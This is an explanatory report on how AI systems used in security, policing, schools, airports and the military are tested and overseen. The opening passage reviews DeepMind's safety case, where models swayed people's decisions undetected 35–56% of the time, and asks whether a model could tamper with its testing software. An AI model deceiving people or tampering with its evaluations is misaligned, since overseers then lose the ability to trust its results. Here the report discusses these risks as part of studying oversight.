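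The second premise rested on tests, but many of them added little evidence. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim meaningful support. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that the model could not reliably do those tasks, but weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use.

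One counter-case challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. In DeepMind's own tests, models had swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Another argued that no set of test scores, however good, could justify deploying a system capable of severe harm, because the scores leave four things open:

- whether the deployed version is the one that the testers examined;
- whether the testing software works, and whether the model could have tampered with it;
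- whether anyone in the company can stop a release when there is commercial pressure to go ahead;
- whether the people doing the safety work are competent and free to report problems.

A buyer of any AI security system could ask the same questions. Answering them takes change records, interviews and inspections, which a company may not want to provide unless a customer or regulator insists.

The reviewers judged DeepMind's case by the standards for a deployment decision, though it may not have been written to support one, and DeepMind may hold internal records that would answer some of the criticisms. They praised the company for publishing at all and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They gave no evidence that AI developers with better processes have had fewer failures. Their argument against relying on tests alone rests largely on the practice of aviation, nuclear power,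 car making and medicine, so its strength depends on how comparable AI is to those industries.

### How far the comparison holds

Process evidence, like a short test, does not yield a failure probability. Even when a program meets all 71 objectives for level A, nobody can calculate from this how often it will fail. Aviation engineers still have grounds for trusting a new program developed this way, because of the record of earlier programs developed the same way. Machine learning has no comparable record in critical roles. For now, process evidence about AI is better at exposing bad work, such as including test images in the training data, than at proving that careful work is sufficient.

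General-purpose models raise a different difficulty, because the first five steps depend on a known environment. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest that model developers study some representative uses in detail, while whoever builds a particular application does the full analysis. This is feasible for security roles, because an Army contractor knows which network its agent is supposed to defend, even though Anthropic may not know where Claude will be used. The contractor still faces the problem of steps 6 and 7, since nobody understands in detail how the model inside the agent works.

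People in aviation, nuclear power and medicine also learned from decades of accidents, and AI has not had that much time. They learned partly because airlines and reactor operators had to report what went wrong, and investigators had the power to find out why. If a police force or school quietly switches off a faulty detector, other buyers cannot learn from the failure.

An autopilot seldom faces an enemy, but nuclear engineers have to plan for one. They define a *design basis threat*, the most capable attacker that a plant has to withstand. A buyer of AI could do the same, so that red teams know whom to imitate. However, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be hard to list threats that cover enough of what could happen to an AI system.

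Their most practical suggestion is to rely less on the AI. A *guard* is a simpler, separate system that monitors a few important measurements and intervenes when they leave a safe range. A reactor's protection system, for example, can work from a few readings of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity without modelling everything in the core. Engineers can then concentrate on showing that the guard works.

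Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built something similar for a simplified collision-avoidance system. The correct advice for every situation can be listed in a table, but full-scale tables are too large for the computers on board. They trained a neural network to reproduce the table, compared the two at every entry and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In the best designs, the network got at least 97% of entries right. In flight, the system would check the stored corrections first and use the network only if it found none. The combination matched the original table at every entry and took up almost a thousand times less space for horizontal manoeuvres.

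This works because engineers already had a table of the right answers and could check them all. Nobody has such a table for attacks on a network. A guard can still block certain commands from a network agent, such as any that would disconnect a hospital, regardless of why the agent issued them. Progent, the defence that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model, works this way. But blocking actions doesn't help when the agent fails to detect an attack, or when a weapons scanner misses a weapon, which is the scanner's worst failure.

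Limiting the conditions of use has a similar weakness. A regulator could approve a face matcher only for well-lit streets and require it to switch off in poor light. This would spare passers-by some false matches, but a wanted man who knew the rule could avoid the matcher by going out after dark.

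## How have tested AI systems fared in policing, schools and airports?

Almost everyone that scanners and face matchers check is harmless, so even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. This problem would exist even if nobody tried to outwit the systems.

### Thousands of false alarms for each weapon

Suppose one visitor in 100,000 carries a weapon, and a scanner catches 95% of weapons and wrongly flags 2% of other visitors. For every 100,000 visitors, it raises an average of 0.95 true alarms and 2,000 false ones, or about 2,100 false alarms for each true one. In a school where 1,500 pupils each enter once a day, staff would deal with about 30 false alarms every morning, while an armed pupil would arrive about once every 67 school days.

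A laboratory test can make a scanner's alarms look more reliable than they would be at a school, because testers send through far more weapons than a school would see. If 1,000 volunteers walk through with a weapon and 1,000 without, the same scanner raises 950 true alarms and 20 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are correct. At the school, fewer than one alarm in 2,000 is correct. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, since a scanner that never sounded an alarm would correctly classify 99.999% of visitors there.

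For the people searching bags, lowering the false alarm rate matters more than catching more weapons. By the same arithmetic, catching every weapon would still leave 2,000 false alarms for each true one, but reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about 105.

New York's police tried Evolv's weapons scanners at 20 subway stations in 2024. According to the city's figures, 2,749 scans found 12 knives and no guns, and produced 118 false alarms, about ten for each knife.

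Some systems can be useful even when their targets are rare. By the Metropolitan Police's own count, its live face-matching cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which only ten were wrong. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, which is low enough for the system to be useful in a crowd where few people are wanted. But eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which the overall rate does not show.

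### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A face matcher gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a match. Lowering the threshold produces more *false positives*, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, and raising it produces more *false negatives*, in which the software fails to match photographs of the same person. A buyer who doesn't know the threshold can therefore learn little from an accuracy figure.

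The same threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published test results for 189 algorithms that developers had chosen to submit, based on about 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes more. They were generally higher for women than for men, and in many algorithms higher for Black and Asian people than for white people. Some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives. To make such comparisons, NIST can set the threshold using one group and apply it to the others. *Annex 16*, NIST's results for an algorithm called 3divi-0, uses thresholds that give white men false positive rates of 0.03% to 30% and charts the errors for other groups at the same thresholds.

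The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software looks for similar faces among photographs of people police have detained. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests with pictures of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, and a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs. The collection contained the right person in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, so any match in those was a false positive.

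| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: everyone | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

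With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A supplier could truthfully advertise this as 99.9% accuracy. Yet at a threshold of 0.80, when the person was not in the collection, the software produced a false match in nearly one in ten searches for Black women, compared with one in 1,000 for white women.

Real searches are harder than these. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas security cameras often produce poor pictures. The real database is also about 100 times larger, at some 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). A larger database produces more false matches, as a longer watchlist does. If every comparison had the same small, independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% against 180,000 images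 would become about 19% against 19 million. This is a crude estimate, since the real database has a different mix of people.

The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false positive in such a search harms someone whose photograph the police already hold, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The wrongly matched person may become a suspect.

### A stricter threshold that lasted a month

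The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had commissioned the test and received initial findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the problem that September, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

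The police had a real operational concern, but the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many good leads they lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated the false positives and lost only about seven correct matches in every hundred. If the same had happened in police work, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. However, poor security camera images tend to score lower even when the match is correct, so the change may also have removed many useful leads. The public cannot work out which effect was larger, because the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use.

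The country's data protection regulator, the ICO, could not intervene earlier because it learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told it sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office published the results on 4 December. Police were also using an old version of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that they had version 5.5 when the current one was 5.9, and that the maker says later upgrades significantly reduced bias.

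The Home Office has chosen replacement software from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, within one range of thresholds, the software found the right person in every search and made no false matches. The Home Office now calls it "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

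The test does not fully support that claim. The searches used the same 401 volunteers. If each person counts as one trial, a perfect result shows only that the error rate is below about one in 134, with 95% confidence. Differences between groups also reappeared outside the best range of settings. At a stricter setting that found 95% of people overall, the software found 97.4% of Asian people but 92.5% of Black people. The new software is probably much better than the old, but its fairness still depends on where police set the threshold. Forces will be able to introduce it from 2027, almost three years after the ministry received the first findings about the old software.

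### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, while the old software was still in use, police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. They held him for almost ten hours over a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that the software had matched him with footage of the suspect. Choudhury said that the man in the footage was noticeably younger and that only their curly hair was similar.

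Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had wrongly arrested him once before. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) lists other warning signs officers could have noticed: he had no convictions, and the photograph was more than four years older than the burglary.

To guard against such mistakes, a trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews the match and looks for other evidence. Two months before the arrest, police wrote that forces knew of no wrongful arrests from these searches. Officers looked at the pictures and still made the arrest, perhaps because of automation bias. Thames Valley Police later told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The force denied racial profiling,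 saying officers had made their own assessment.

A single arrest is not enough to calculate an error rate. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, and nobody has published a count of how many result in officers questioning the wrong person. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the software.

### What the court decided in Bridges

A perfectly accurate face matcher could still be unlawful, as a Welsh case shows. South Wales Police used live face matching about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned half a million faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had twice been near the cameras, challenged the practice. In *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled in his favour on three of his five grounds.

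His most important success was over how much discretion officers had. Neither the law nor the force's policies made clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could set up the cameras. The Court of Appeal found that "too much discretion is currently left to individual police officers". The interference with privacy therefore lacked the legal basis that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. No accuracy test could have fixed this, because even a system that matches faces without error can pick out people whom the police have no good reason to look for.

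The court also found that the force had broken its duty to consider equality by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. There was no clear evidence of bias, but the law still required the force to test for it. The force's data protection assessment was also inadequate.

The Court of Appeal rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate, agreeing with the lower court that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him minor. It therefore required clearer rules for live face matching but did not ban it. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later commissioned a test by the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory found settings at which their live system showed no statistically significant difference between groups, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition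 technology*.

Police forces can write many of these rules themselves. In April 2026, the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy on live face matching in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The judges rejected the argument that the policy still left officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use the cameras, Local Government Lawyer reports. A lawful policy does not ensure that the software identifies people correctly. Police stopped one of the claimants, community worker Shaun Thompson, in central London after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

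Britain still has no specific law on police face matching and no equivalent of the EU AI Act's duties for police systems. In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a law on face matching. Police technologies would have to be independently tested for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to bar a force that broke the rules from using them. Under these plans, a bad test result would therefore have consequences, at least in extreme cases.

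The government has yet to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans but asks who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Until the answers are in law, police chiefs can still lower a threshold, as they did in 2024, because the fairer one produces fewer leads.

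### Evolv and the knife in Utica

Weapons scanners in American schools were subject to even less outside control. Evolv claimed that its scanners would ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, be more accurate than metal detectors and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. EFF notes that the FTC, in its complaint, called the distinction between "weapons detection" and metal detection a marketing one, since the scanners detect only metal.

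In 2021 a centre for sports security at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's scanner and published a favourable report. IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, later obtained a fuller private version. The BBC reported in 2022 that this version showed the scanner had missed large knives in ten of 24 walk-throughs (42%). Schools that read only the public report could not have known about these misses. Although it takes hundreds of trials to show that a scanner is good, 24 were enough to show that this one had trouble detecting large knives. By the same kind of calculation as for a clean record, the true miss rate for those knives was probably at least 24%.

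Evolv also said a British government security agency had tested its technology. The agency told the BBC that it did not do that kind of testing, and Evolv changed its wording. A private company had run the tests using the agency's standards, but said it had not validated the system.

In October 2022 a pupil at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner and stabbed another pupil. The district had spent nearly $4 million on the scanners. It replaced those at Proctor with metal detectors but kept using the rest because it could not afford a new system. The following year Evolv offered a more sensitive setting to find more knives. The company warned that the setting would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff, according to Government Technology.

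The FTC acted in November 2024, two years after the stabbing. It had no power to decide whether a scanner was good enough for a school, so it relied on a general law against deceiving customers. According to Inside Global Tech, its complaint accused Evolv of "false or unsupported claims" about what the scanners could detect. Evolv paid no fine, but the settlement barred it from making such claims again and let schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them.

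The settlement was useful, but it was an odd remedy for a safety problem because it did not require the scanners to catch any particular share of knives. A company that honestly advertised a poor scanner would have broken no rule. Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that many schools kept their scanners, though Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund owned Evolv shares at the time. The schools may have had good reasons, since a scanner that misses many knives can still find guns and discourage some pupils from bringing them, and other methods have drawbacks too. But each school had to decide without a common standard or full test results.

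Honest advertising would not have helped the teenagers at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where a gun detector mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun in October 2025. Omnilert, which makes the detector, told the BBC that its own reviewers had looked at the image before passing it to the school district. The district's safety staff cancelled the alert, but the principal did not see the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help.

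Omnilert acknowledged that the object was not a gun but said that "the process functioned as intended". That may be true, since the software is designed to send doubtful images to people. However, nobody outside the company and the district had set a limit on how often the process could end with armed police surrounding a pupil, or required a test of the whole process from camera to police response.

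### Airports: certified machines and undercover testers

Airport scanners also use software to find threats, but governments decide which machines are good enough. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, Congress passed a law that barred regulators from making airlines install explosives detectors before certifying that the machines detect the types and amounts of explosive likely to destroy an aircraft. The law called for testing under realistic conditions, with methods devised with help from outside scientists. A government laboratory in New Jersey runs the tests, and the exact requirements are secret.

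Airports face the same shortage of real threats as schools. In 2015 American screeners found 2,653 guns in cabin bags among about 708 million passengers, about one for every 267,000 people. Nobody can tell from that figure how many guns they missed. Airports deal with this partly by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures screeners see, which keeps staff alert and measures how many they catch. Governments also send undercover testers through checkpoints.

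In June 2015 ABC News reported that testers working for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who is independent of the screening agency, had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that his auditors had no special training and had found consistent results at all eight airports they tried. He blamed technology, procedures and human error, only some of which certification had covered.

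The homeland security secretary quickly moved the agency's acting head to another job and ordered new training for screeners and new tests of the equipment. When the inspector general repeated the exercise in 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of about 80%. The law had made it possible to expose the problem and remove the person in charge, but the checkpoints had improved only a little after two years.

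European regulators had more success with a fault in the scanners themselves. The EU had approved newer cabin-bag scanners, which build a three-dimensional image, to check bottles larger than the usual 100 millilitres. On 31 July 2024 the European Commission announced that the old limit would apply again from 1 September at every EU airport that used them. It cited a technical issue, not a new threat, and gave few details. Airports that had bought the expensive machines early complained that the decision penalised them. In July 2025 the EU approved an updated version of one manufacturer's scanner, and airports such as Rome Fiumicino began to allow larger bottles again.

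The fault reached service despite approval, but within about a month regulators could restrict how every airport used the machines. They also had a simple fallback, because staff could enforce the 100-millilitre rule without the new software. Police had a similar fallback, a higher threshold, which they used for one month.

| | Police database searches in Britain | Evolv scanners in US schools | Airport screening |
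|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the standard | Police chiefs chose the threshold | Each school, relying largely on the seller's claims | Governments, partly in secret |
| Who tested | A national laboratory, for the Home Office | A university centre, which left poor results out of its public report | Government-approved laboratories, then undercover testers |
| What followed a bad result | A stricter threshold for one month, and new software from 2027 | A false-advertising case two years after the stabbing | In the EU, a restriction within weeks; in the US, a new agency head and more training |

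The quality of the test does not explain these differences. The National Physical Laboratory's careful, independent work found a serious problem, but the people who received the results also wanted as many leads as possible. The European Commission could restrict the scanners without losing anything it needed for its own work. These few prominent cases cannot show how often either arrangement fails. The American checkpoints are also a reason not to expect too much from legal power, because it is easier to order a lower limit on bottles at every airport than to make tens of thousands of screeners notice a rare threat.

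## What happens to military testing when its rules can be waived?

The American armed services test their own weapons. An independent Pentagon office oversees the most important tests and reports to Congress, a role similar to that of the inspector general who checks airport screening. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut about three quarters of its civilian posts. The following January he ordered the creation of a board that can waive rules, including some on testing, to get AI into service faster. The board cannot waive an act of Congress, so its effect on testing depends on which rules are law and which are the department's own.

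### How the Pentagon tests a weapon

The military services first run developmental tests to check whether a weapon meets its specification. Ordinary soldiers then use it in operational tests, often against a mock enemy. Each service has a separate organisation for operational tests so that the officers buying a weapon do not also evaluate it.

Those organisations still belong to the service that wants the weapon. In 1983 Congress added a more independent evaluator, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office reports to lawmakers each year on expensive weapon programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The director approves the operational test plans for major weapons and reports on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon worked. The manufacturer's employees may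 take part in those tests only by doing jobs they would also do in combat.

Realistic tests can end a programme. In 1985 they showed that the Sergeant York, a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun, could not cope with the aircraft it was supposed to shoot down. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

The law forbids full production of a major weapon until the operational tests are complete and the director has reported on them, but the report doesn't have to be favorable. The director can't stop a secretary from buying a weapon that works badly. The law does ensure that Congress, which pays for the weapon, hears about the problem before full production begins.

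### A directive the department can rewrite

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets further requirements for weapons that choose their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

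Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles. A weapon must work in realistic tests against an opponent who adapts, and developers must test it again after changing its software. It must also let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

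Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 resembles regulation, but it is an instruction from the department's leaders to their own staff. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, though not a separate legal review, and the department can rewrite the whole directive. Outsiders have little idea how often it does either. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A legislative provision in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make notice of waivers a requirement in the US Code. Notice would make waivers easier to count but would not prevent them.

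### The cuts to the test office

Hegseth's May 2025 order cut DOT&E from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. He said an internal review had found redundant work that no statute required, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that weapons might reach troops sooner but without an essential independent check (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

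The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The staff who assess individual weapons said they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Gaps appeared in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deceiving sensors, an obvious way to attack a weapon that relies on AI to interpret sensor data. The end of a support contract also disrupted the testing office's access to test data for about two months.

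By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts, but the recovery was uneven. According to GAO's published staffing figures, the group that assesses cyber defences had nine posts, compared with ten before the cuts, while the group for land warfare had five, down from 19.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Some removals were harmless, because the Pentagon had cancelled the programme, merged it with another or finished testing it. In other cases, the office decided the programme no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programmes for every authorised post, up from about two before the cuts.

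Test oversight is thinnest on the programmes the Pentagon is trying to move fastest. The *middle tier of acquisition* pathway lets the services build prototypes and field new equipment without many of the usual steps. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on this pathway. Congress had given the office $10.6 million two years earlier to expand this oversight. The pathway lies outside the office's formal mandate, and the office's staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. Even a statute that nobody can waive therefore offers less protection than it appears to if a service can choose a pathway where it doesn't apply.

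GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because an office that oversees 15 of 110 programmes is poorly placed to find problems in the other 95.

The public can also now see less about how weapons perform in tests. The office removed all its public reports from its website, and in August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The annual reports had been one of the few places where taxpayers, allied governments and soldiers could read about a weapon's faults. Secrecy has a military justification, because enemies could use the information, but the office had published reports for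 years while leaving out sensitive details. The office had also missed Congress's deadline for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The report was due within 60 days of the passage of the 2026 spending law, and by May the office had not submitted it.

A second office, charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI, had an even worse staff shortage. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

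### Thirty days from public release to military use

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when they buy models. The department must also eliminate "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

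The table shows what this means for four kinds of requirement.

| Requirement | Source | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational tests and an independent report before full production of a major weapon | Statute | Congress |
| Live-fire tests of whether a major weapon survives attack | Statute | The secretary, after certifying to Congress that full tests would be impractical and too expensive |
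| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, for an urgent military need |
| Other department rules on testing AI | Department policy | The Barrier Removal Board |

The board's authority, read literally, also covers Directive 3000.09, because no statute required the directive's senior review when Hegseth created the board. The strategy does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether he intended this.

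A 30-day limit favours tests of the model over tests of the people and equipment around it, where automation bias and missed cancellations cause trouble. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 takes 2,995 failure-free trials, or about 100 a day, which is easy if a computer can generate and score them. But a realistic exercise with troops, vehicles and an opposing force can take months to organise.

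Hegseth's alternative is "continuous field experimentation", in which troops try a system, report problems within days and quickly get an improved version. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an office assistant saves time, but it is much riskier with a weapon, which may kill someone before the feedback arrives. The measures of progress he ordered include speed of deployment, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of a model's answers. He did not ask for a count of mistakes, though the effect on missions may reflect some of them.

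*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that officials can now negotiate away oversight that used to be a baseline. Its strongest point is that deciding which requirements are safe to waive takes at least as much expertise as applying them, yet the department was giving officials more power to waive rules while losing experienced buyers to retirement, buyouts and redundancy.

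### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum President Biden issued in 2024. The framework accompanying Biden's memorandum banned certain uses of AI and required risk assessments and tests for others. Agencies could already waive some of those requirements under that framework.

The four pillars of Trump's memorandum are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires agencies to test their AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is more than most benchmarks are designed to measure. Trump also asked for plans for a national security test range for AI, if Congress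 provides the money.

Three of the documents he ordered bear directly on testing:

- an update of Directive 3000.09, due within 90 days, or by 3 September 2026;
- a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due the same day;
- standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, due within 120 days, or by 3 October.

As far as is publicly known, none of them had appeared by early December. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the test methods may be classified and need publication only "where appropriate". But a contractor or an allied government cannot yet compare the promised assurance with the procedure for checking it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues more generally that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and calls on Congress to put the main parts of the memorandum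 into law.

Trump set strict conditions for one kind of waiver. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. To keep such a company, an agency's head must personally report the exception to the White House within 30 days, and the exception can last no more than a year. Hegseth's strategy has no comparable time limit or reporting duty for waived tests. The administration could apply the same conditions to testing without slowing down any project that had a good reason for an exception.

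The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would make the directive's review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. DOT&E would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut DOT&E's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

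### Targeting software and the Minab school

Software such as Maven does not fit easily into these rules. A person picks each target and orders the strike, so Maven by itself does not meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. But it can determine which targets the person sees and which weapons the person considers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should revise the directive to treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

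Testing the whole chain matters because errors accumulate along it. Suppose an image model identifies a building, a database supplies its current use, a program estimates who is nearby, and an operator checks the result. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 81% of the time, and about 185 of every 1,000 targets would involve at least one error. These figures are invented, and the real ones are not public. In practice, a good operator may catch an earlier mistake but may also check less carefully because the previous steps look convincing, and testing each step separately cannot show which effect is stronger.

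The pace of operations makes this worse. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people were working in parallel, so each had longer than that, but an operational test that gave operators an hour per target would have revealed little about how they would perform that day.

The strike on the primary school in Minab came on the same day. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran in Maven at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,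 said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

It is not established that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that better software would have saved the people in it. If an old record was to blame, an image model could have recognised the building perfectly without detecting that children were inside. To catch a mistake like that before a war, testers would have to plant outdated records in an exercise and see whether anyone noticed. They could do this with Maven as it is, without inspecting its models.

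As Amodei's uncertainty shows, a developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still be unable to see what a classified user does with it. Only the military, or an investigator with access to its records, can find out whether the software contributed to a strike. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would at least preserve the evidence.

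### What delay costs

Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A serious argument supports this claim. In 2007, roadside bombs were killing American soldiers in Iraq in vehicles with too little armour. The Pentagon bought thousands of mine-resistant trucks and sent them to the war before testing was complete. Waiting for the full results would have left soldiers in vehicles already known to be dangerous.

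The same can apply to AI. Suppose 100 attack drones approach a base each month, and the current defence stops 50 of them while a new one would stop 80. Each month of further testing lets through 30 drones that the new defence would have stopped. The resulting losses do not appear in any test report, and no official is likely to lose a job over them, but a failure of the new system would bring an inquiry. Officials may therefore keep testing even when deploying the system would be better for the soldiers.

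A country that takes two years to approve each model will face its rivals with a model that is two years old. In Google DeepMind's experiment with cooperating attack programs, the newest Gemini model resisted the attacks far more often than an older one. An army that kept the older model in service while testing the newer one would have been using the weaker system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular system, delaying it also leads to more civilian deaths.

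But getting a weapon to troops early helps only if it works. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the Navy had hardly ever fired with a live warhead because torpedoes were expensive. It ran too deep, and its detonators often failed or went off early. Crews reported the faults, the officials responsible for the torpedo blamed the crews, and the Navy did not fix the last major defect until the autumn of 1943. A few dozen realistic shots before the war would probably have exposed the problem. Hegseth's strategy relies on feedback from the field, but the Navy had that feedback in 1942, and the officials who received it did not want to believe it.

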